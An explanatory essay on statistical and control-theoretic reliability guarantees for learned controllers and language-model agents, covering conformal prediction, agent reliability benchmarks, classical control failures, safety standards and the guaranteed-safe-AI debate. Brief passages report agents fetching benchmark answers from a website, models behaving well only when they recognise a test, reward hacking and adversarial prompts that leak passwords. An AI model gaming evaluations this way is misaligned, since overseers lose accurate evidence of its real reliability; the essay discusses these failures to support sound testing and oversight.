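Suppose an agent's task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the agent completes 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, of its tasks. It completes more if errors tend to occur together. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one is no more than the sum of the 20 individual chances, which is 20 per cent, so the agent completes at least 80 per cent of its tasks.

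To complete 99 per cent of 20-step tasks, an agent has to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, showing this takes 6,000 steps without an error. That is the same amount of work as 300 complete tasks, which would show the 99 per cent rate directly if none failed. Testing complete tasks is also more reliable, because an early mistake can put the agent in a situation that tests of single steps never include. The agent can also still pass a complete task if it notices and repairs its errors.

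### Conformal prediction

The rule of three bounds how often something goes wrong. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around the next prediction, such as a network's estimate of the drone's height from a camera image.

1. Collect images with known heights that played no part in training, for example nine of them.
2. Sort the network's errors on these images by size. Say they are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20 and 35 centimetres.
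3. To cover the true height with probability 1 − α, take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 80 per cent, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 20 centimetres.
4. Give every new estimate a margin of 20 centimetres either way.

The proof ranks the error on the next image together with the nine old ones. If the ten errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It lies within the margin if its rank is 8 or lower, which has a probability of 80 per cent. The argument needs no other assumption, so it works for any network and any distribution of errors.

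Higher coverage takes more data. A margin with 95 per cent coverage needs at least 19 images, and a miss rate of 1 in 6,000 for the drone's messages needs 5,999 messages. The rule of three required three times as many because its guarantee is stronger. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. If the margin is set to the largest error in 5,999 messages, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true miss rate is above 1 in 6,000. With 18,000 messages, that chance falls to 5 per cent.

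The guarantee also averages over situations. If a fifth of the images come from night flights, an 80 per cent margin could be right for every daytime image and wrong for every night image.

### When a system changes its own data

Exchangeability fails if the system's actions affect the data it later receives. Suppose the drone flies higher with the new estimator than it did on the calibration flights, and errors are twice as large at that height. An error then stays within the 20-centimetre margin only if it would have been at most 10 centimetres before. Five of the nine calibration errors were that small, so coverage drops to roughly 55 per cent. Recalibrating on the new flights changes the margin, which may change the flights again, just as each new price forecast shifted the prices. If the new conditions change no event's probability by more than 5 percentage points, coverage falls by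 at most 5 points.

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption and learns from its misses. It replaces the fixed α in step 3 with a working level α_t, which it updates after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − m_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and m_t is 1 if the true height fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and so widens the next margin, and a hit narrows it slightly. At α_t = 0 or below, the margin covers every height, so the next prediction can't miss. At 1 or above it covers none, so the next prediction must miss. This keeps α_t close to the range from 0 to 1. Adding up T updates gives

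share of misses − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT),

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows. With α and α₁ at 0.2 and γ at 0.05, between 18.3 and 20.5 per cent of 1,000 predictions miss, whatever images arrive and however the drone's own flying affects them.

This guarantee applies only to the long-run share of misses, not to any particular prediction. If α_t starts at 0.2, five misses in a row bring it to zero. The margin then covers every height, which is correct but useless to a controller. The method also needs the true height after each prediction, and by then a miss may have caused a crash.

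### Statistical certificates for a region of attraction

Sampling can also replace the verifier in a stability argument when there are too many state variables to prove that V decreases throughout a set V ≤ c. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses samples to estimate the largest value of dV/dt in the set, and leaves the region around the equilibrium to a separate proof.

The program starts many random walks in the set and pushes each one towards higher values of dV/dt while adding noise. It divides the final values into blocks and keeps the largest from each. Extreme value theory describes how these maxima are distributed, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. Under the method's assumptions, the distribution has a finite upper end, which equals the true maximum of dV/dt. The program fits the distribution and estimates its upper end, then refits it to resampled data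 to get an upper confidence bound. If that bound is below zero, the program accepts the set and tries a larger one.

On a standard oscillator with two state variables, SCORE certified 83 per cent of the true region at 99 per cent confidence, while an exact method using the same V certified 95 per cent. With a simpler V that the researchers trained themselves, SCORE certified 37 per cent. It also accepted a set for a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, while no competing method handled more than 20. But that system was linear, so an ordinary eigenvalue calculation can determine its stability exactly.

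The upper end is also hard to estimate when there are many dimensions. The fitted distribution has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and its upper end is μ − σ/ξ. For an ordinary rounded peak in N dimensions, ξ is −2/N, so with N = 500 the upper end is 250σ above μ. If the fit gives −0.005 instead of −0.004, the estimate drops to 200σ above μ, which could change the verdict from violation to acceptance.

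The confidence level, nominally 99.99 per cent for the large system, assumes that the walks have settled into their long-run distribution. Zanotta and colleagues accept that finite runs can't generally establish this, and they call the result a conditional certificate. If the samples are off by up to 5 percentage points, the confidence level falls to 94.99 per cent, by the same rule as for conformal prediction. If every walk misses a narrow peak, the peak can't be detected from the data.

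### Measuring the reliability of agents

A single success rate leaves out much of what an operator needs to know about a language-model agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates four aspects of reliability.

| Aspect | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs agree? | Outcomes, actions and costs over five runs of each task |
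| Robustness | Do small changes matter? | Accuracy with tool failures, altered data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match success? | The agent's rating of its own answer, from 0 to 100, compared with the result |
| Safety | How much harm do violations do? | Share of tasks that break a rule, times the severity, as judged by a language model |

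The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The outcome consistency of a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, and four successes score 0.36. An agent with 60 per cent accuracy scores 1 if it always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks, but about 0.23 on average over five runs if it has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task. The first agent is much easier to use, because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

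Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They conclude that accuracy improved rapidly over two years but reliability improved only slightly. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and rewording an instruction tended to hurt performance more than a failing tool did.

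Reliability has nevertheless risen with capability. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92. Most of the gap between the five most and five least reliable agents comes from predictability, but the predictability score partly measures accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result. An agent that always reported 80 per cent confidence would score 0.84 if it were right 80 per cent of the time, but 0.48 if it were right 20 per cent of the time. The tracker's most accurate agent, at 80 per cent, scored 0.81, so it would have scored higher by reporting 80 per cent confidence every time. Newer models' confidence ratings match their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA the ratings have not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

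The benchmarks are also small for claims about rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that passed all 26 customer-service tasks could still fail 11 per cent of new ones. Repeating each task five times does not make the sample five times larger, because the repeats share the same difficulties. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, which makes average severity hard to measure. If one failure in 500 is catastrophic, a sample of 200 failures has about a two-in-three chance of containing no catastrophic ones.

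### When test results do not transfer

A test supports claims only about the conditions it sampled. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it has run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule of three then puts its failure rate below one in 11,700 hours, but the program fails the next day. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour. This matters for agents with a memory, which may work well when the memory is empty but badly after a month of use. A new version of the software needs a new test, and so does an agent whose provider has updated the underlying model.

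A low failure rate under normal use does not show that a system is safe from an adversary. If one prompt in a billion makes an agent leak a password, a test of a million random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time. Without a certificate, such as one from randomized smoothing, testers have to search for failures as an attacker would, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none. Rabanser and colleagues do not include adversarial attacks in their measurements.

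A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Princeton University reports many GAIA runs in which agents went straight to a website that held the benchmark's answers. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of test cases and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real. 300 tests have a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model recognises those too. Testers can replay real requests, which are harder to tell from actual use, and audit a random sample of what the model does in deployment. If the audited failure rate is clearly higher than the tested one, the test results don't apply to real use, whatever the cause.

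## Why guarantees from industrial control may not carry over

Besides testing, refinery engineers analyse a model of the plant, leave a margin for the model's errors and install separate equipment that shuts the plant down if control fails. Each of these three steps depends on assumptions that machines usually satisfy but AI agents often do not.

### What industry means by a guarantee

An engineer starts with a model of the plant and validates it against measurements. The controller then stays fixed and holds the plant at a setpoint, such as a temperature of 180 degrees. Two margins describe how wrong the model can be before the control loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can have, measured in degrees of a cycle at the frequency where its gain is 1.

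The drone becomes unstable when kT reaches π/2. With k = 2 and a constant delay of T = 0.3 seconds, its gain margin is 2.6 and its phase margin is 56 degrees, equivalent to another 0.49 seconds of delay. Each margin assumes that nothing else changes. If the gain doubles to 4 and the delay rises to 0.4 seconds, kT is 1.6, just over the limit, and the drone becomes unstable, even though it would remain stable under either change alone.

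Margins do not cover broken parts. The general standard IEC 61508 addresses those by setting four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as opening a valve when the pressure gets too high.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if rarely used | Dangerous failures per hour, if used often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
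| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once a year, and the owner accepts one explosion in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which is level 3. Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often one will jam. Software does not wear out, and testing it for the hours that the higher levels require is not feasible, so the standard instead prescribes methods for developing and checking it.

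With one bad message in 6,000 and 360 messages an hour, the drone's language model averages 0.06 bad messages an hour. If each were dangerous, that rate would be 6,000 times the highest allowed at level 1.

Most of these safety functions also need a safe state in which the plant can do no harm, such as a furnace with its fuel valve closed. Not every machine has a safe state that is easy to reach, since a drone, for example, will fall if it cuts its motors in mid-air.

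### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Even in conventional control, a guarantee can disappear when an engineer adds a standard component. A linear-quadratic regulator uses the gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. With exact measurements of every state variable, the loop stays stable as long as the actuator is more than half as strong as expected, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Few plants have a sensor for every state variable, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which calculates the best estimate of the state from noisy measurements. In 1978, John Doyle proved that the combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

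His example is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w.

The sensor reads x₁ plus noise, w is a random disturbance, and m is the actuator's true strength, which the filter assumes to be 1. Let q be the weight on errors and σ the assumed strength of the disturbance. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

When the actuator has exactly its nominal strength (m = 1), the loop is stable for every positive q and σ, so the usual stability proof is correct. But with q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only for m between 0.92 and 1.056, so an actuator 6 per cent too strong destabilises it. With q = σ = 10,000, an actuator 0.01 per cent too strong does the same. The filter uses the nominal strength to predict the effect of each command, so an error in that strength corrupts the estimate the controller acts on.

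Engineers had often raised these two weights to try to make a design less sensitive to errors, but in this example doing so removes what little margin there is. If the designer instead assumes that the disturbance enters only the second equation, alongside the command, and makes σ very large, the same plant with q = 1 tolerates any m from 0.47 to about 167. Controllers with filters can therefore be robust, but engineers have to check the margins of each design.

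Developers often validate learned components separately, which does not guarantee that the combined system is stable. For example, a controller with a stability proof that assumes exact measurements can form an unstable loop with a neural network that estimates the state accurately on test images.

### Adaptive controllers that drift into instability

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains during operation, as a language-model agent might. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers were globally asymptotically stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that all these proofs relied on the unrealistic assumption that the designer knows the plant's relative degree. This is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command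 appears in the equation. If the output is a drone's position and the drone reaches its commanded speed immediately, the relative degree is 1. It is higher if the motors take time to respond.

Their simulated plant responds roughly as dy/dt = −y + 2u, with an additional lag that is about 15 times faster and missing from the designer's model. When the target is zero, the controller applies u = −Ky and adjusts K by the rule

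dK/dt = y².

The gain K can never fall. Without disturbances this is harmless, because the output y goes to zero and K settles. But if a constant disturbance D adds to the output, y settles near D/(1 + 2K), which is never zero, so K keeps growing.

In the designer's model, the loop is stable for every positive K, but with the extra lag it becomes unstable when K exceeds 17. Substituting y = D/(1 + 2K) into the rule shows that (1 + 2K)³/6 grows by D² every second. Starting from K = 0.65 with D = 3, K reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. With a disturbance one tenth as large, this takes 100 times as long, or 22 hours. The output looks steady for most of that time, so an hour-long test would not reveal the problem.

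Rohrs and colleagues simulated this case and saw the output stay settled for a long time before the loop became unstable. Oscillating disturbances caused the same drift. With a constant target, no algorithm they analysed could counter the drift at any frequency they tried. Real plants always have some disturbance of this kind, such as the hum from mains electricity. A sine wave in the target could also destabilise the loop, but only at certain frequencies. One at 16.1 radians per second did, while a slightly larger one at 8 radians per second did not.

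In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The 1985 version applies this conclusion only to the algorithms as published, and recommends a backup controller known to be stable or other "safety nets". In a commentary printed with it, the control theorist Karl Åström suggests pausing adaptation when the signals contain too little information to learn from. Capping K at 10 in ordinary code would also help, because the drift would stop well short of 17.

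Later work produced more robust designs. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) explains this and other failures and how to avoid them. Gregory and Valavani report flight tests in which a newer adaptive controller kept a small unmanned aircraft stable despite artificially added dynamics that its model did not include. The tests used the Rohrs example, which Valavani had also worked on, as their benchmark.

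An X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller crashed in 1967. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* examines how the interaction between the controller and the aircraft might have caused the instability. It then describes a Lyapunov-based controller that accounts for the limits of the aircraft's actuators.

### Which assumptions survive

The table shows whether the assumptions behind an industrial guarantee hold for three kinds of AI system. "By design" means that the assumption does not hold automatically, but engineers can design the system so that it does.

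| Assumption | Learned controller | Language-model agent | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable state and a setpoint | Holds | By design, if the agent only adjusts a plant; no counterpart in many open-ended tasks | By design, if agents exchange numbers; no counterpart for free discussion |
| A validated model | Holds for the plant, within the tested range | Holds for the plant; no counterpart for the agent | No counterpart for how agents react to one another |
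| A fixed controller | Holds once training stops | By design: fixed model version, instructions and memory | By design under one owner; no counterpart if outsiders can join |
| Disturbances with a known limit | Holds for many physical disturbances | By design: hard limits on the agent's settings | By design for numbers, if few agents lie |
| A known maximum delay | Holds | By design: time-outs | By design: time-outs on every exchange |
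| Small changes in input have small effects | Holds, though the provable bound may be loose | By design: limits on how fast commands change; no counterpart for text | As for one agent |
| Backup fails independently | By design: separate shutdown equipment | By design: a backup without AI | By design: a backup without AI; another copy of the same model does not count |
| A safe state | Holds if the plant has one | By design, if actions are reversible; otherwise often no counterpart | By design, if all agents can stop together |

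A learned controller with fixed weights satisfies most of the assumptions behind guarantees from industrial control. The main gap is the range of conditions in which the plant model is valid.

For a language-model agent, ordinary code can enforce limits on delays and failed calls, but a bound on the agent's errors remains an assumption. Du and Chan add that a number written with few digits acts as a rounded signal, whose rounding error also has a known limit. For example, a model that gives heights to the nearest 10 centimetres adds a rounding error of at most 5 centimetres. They also point out that analyses of other learned controllers rely on a limit on how sharply outputs can change, which language models lack.

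An agent that assigns a network's communication links can lower λ₂, which sets how fast the agents are guaranteed to agree, or reduce it to zero by splitting the network. Ordinary code can calculate λ₂ before each change and reject any network where it is below a set minimum. This check restores the assumed minimum rate of agreement, as long as the agents follow the averaging rule.

Restoring a model of how the agents react to one another is harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites evidence that adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins. Testing each algorithm against fixed competitors could easily miss this, because the problem arises from how the algorithms respond to each other.

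### Tasks with no state variable or safe state

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

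The shop's cash and stock are easy to measure, but they are not a complete measure of how well it is doing. Its owner may also care about honesty, safe products and customers' trust, and no agreed list of variables covers everything that matters. For some tasks, people disagree about the goal itself. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency and fairness can favour different applicants and no single decision is clearly correct.

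The disturbances are also hard to bound. An engineer can design for winds up to 20 metres per second, but nobody has a comparable scale for a customer's message. A short, polite request can do more damage than a long hostile one, and customers can invent arguments that no test included.

A shop can at least stop selling, but stopping may be harmful in other tasks. If an agent halts halfway through moving customer records between databases, some records may be missing from both. A software engineer can create a safe state by designing the move so that it either finishes completely or leaves the original records untouched, but no such design can recall an email the agent has already sent.

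Engineers can still guarantee something about an open-ended task by choosing one measurable quantity and limiting it. If ordinary code caps the shop's total spending at $1,000 and prevents any other liabilities, the shop cannot lose more than $1,000, whatever its customers write. This is an invariance guarantee, like the drone's safe set. It limits how much money the shop can lose on the live fish but does not stop the agent from ordering them.

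### Learned control in a working plant

Operators can use learned control without a stability proof for the learned part, as Google does in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different cooling settings will affect energy use, and the system chooses the settings that should use the least energy within the operators' safety constraints.

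The AI system that controls the data centre's cooling discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against a list of constraints, and the data centre's own control system checks them again before carrying them out. Operators can take over at any time, and conventional rules run the cooling if the AI is unavailable. The operators also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for reliability. Savings rose from about 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months.

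This application satisfies many of the assumptions in the table. Temperatures and pressures describe the state, the equipment has known limits, a conventional controller is ready to take over, and the five-minute interval leaves time for the checks. The deployment is good evidence for learned supervision of a slow, well-instrumented plant with a working backup, but weak evidence for an agent operating under none of these conditions.

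### What standards and authorities require

Industrial standards were slow to cover AI. In 2022, KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, noted in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI. The first attempt to fill this gap was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it describes methods but does not set requirements.

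Its planned successor, TS 22440, will set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses and is meant to work alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed in April 2026. IEC 61508 is also being revised. The new software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, when the 2010 edition was still in force.

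People close to this work doubt that the methods are ready. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems. One question in a talk abstract hosted by exida, a certification firm, is whether the methods proposed for TS 22440 are adequate or crucial ones are still missing. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, he expects people would ask why he took the risk, but that one day he might have to explain why he had not used it.

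In December 2025, the US agency CISA and partners from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. The guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems, and it recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

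Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding and requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it does not require a proof or set a failure rate. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which may be achieved through backups and fail-safe plans. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it. For the drone, this should show whether "99 per cent" refers to messages or flights.

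These duties do not apply yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents may also fall outside these rules, because the classification depends partly on a system's intended use. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system avoids the high-risk category only if all of its provider's materials exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

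Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15 suits agents poorly. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and consistency has the same weakness because in practice people measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness. Robustness fits better, but the article treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, and an agent that pursues its goal by unacceptable means may have no technical fault. The companies that deploy agents choose the agents' tools and permissions, yet these companies' only performance-related duties are to monitor the system and keep logs.

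The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models cover more of this. A voluntary code of practice calls for providers of these models to assess loss of control as a specific risk and to test the models as agents with tools, but the result is evidence from testing rather than a guarantee.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think AI developers should have to provide proofs anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

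The strength of this approach is that the world model can be incomplete if it is cautious. The earlier robot needed half a metre to stop before a wall, assuming its brakes achieved 4 metres per second squared. If we know only that they achieve at least 3, the proof can use that figure and require 0.67 metres. The uncertainty makes the robot slower or more cautious, but the guarantee remains valid. The verifier also does not need to understand the AI if a safety filter checks every command. The filter applies the same rule in testing and in use, so an AI gains nothing by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

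AI progress also strengthens the case for this approach. Writing mathematical models and proofs used to take years of expert work, which made the approach look impractical. Language models now propose Lyapunov functions and write proofs that a small, trusted program can check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. The threats that worry people most involve the effects of, for example, a new molecule on the human body or an agent's messages on society. Nobody can model these effects accurately enough, or measure their starting conditions well enough, to prove that an action is harmless. Harm is also hard to define. If a developer substitutes something measurable, the AI can meet the specification while causing harm that the measure leaves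 out, much as in reward hacking.

A safety guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then about 1 per cent. A better verifier cannot improve this bound, and for an open-ended agent nobody knows how to estimate the chance of such an omission.

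Defenders can reply that tests rely on a model too, because testers have to assume that their cases resemble real use. An explicit world model at least lets outsiders look for mistakes. A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they disagree. This works if the error shows up before the damage, as with a gradual loss of braking power, but not if the disaster is the first sign of it. Defenders can also limit the AI to tasks with good models, such as running a power grid, but then the guarantee does not cover general-purpose agents, which critics worry about most.

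The British research agency ARIA put the idea into practice with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to fund a separate organisation to develop AI for this purpose, because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly, and focused on tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. That change supports the claim that AI can do much of the proving, but it doesn't resolve Dickson's objection about whether the models and specifications are right.

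Technical results since 2024 show the same divide. Researchers have verified certificates, or checked them during operation, for physical systems with a few state variables, such as the robot arm and the satellite. Engineers can compare the equations for these systems with measurements. The guarantee by Singh and colleagues for generated text covers only a classifier's toxicity rating, not whether the text is harmful.
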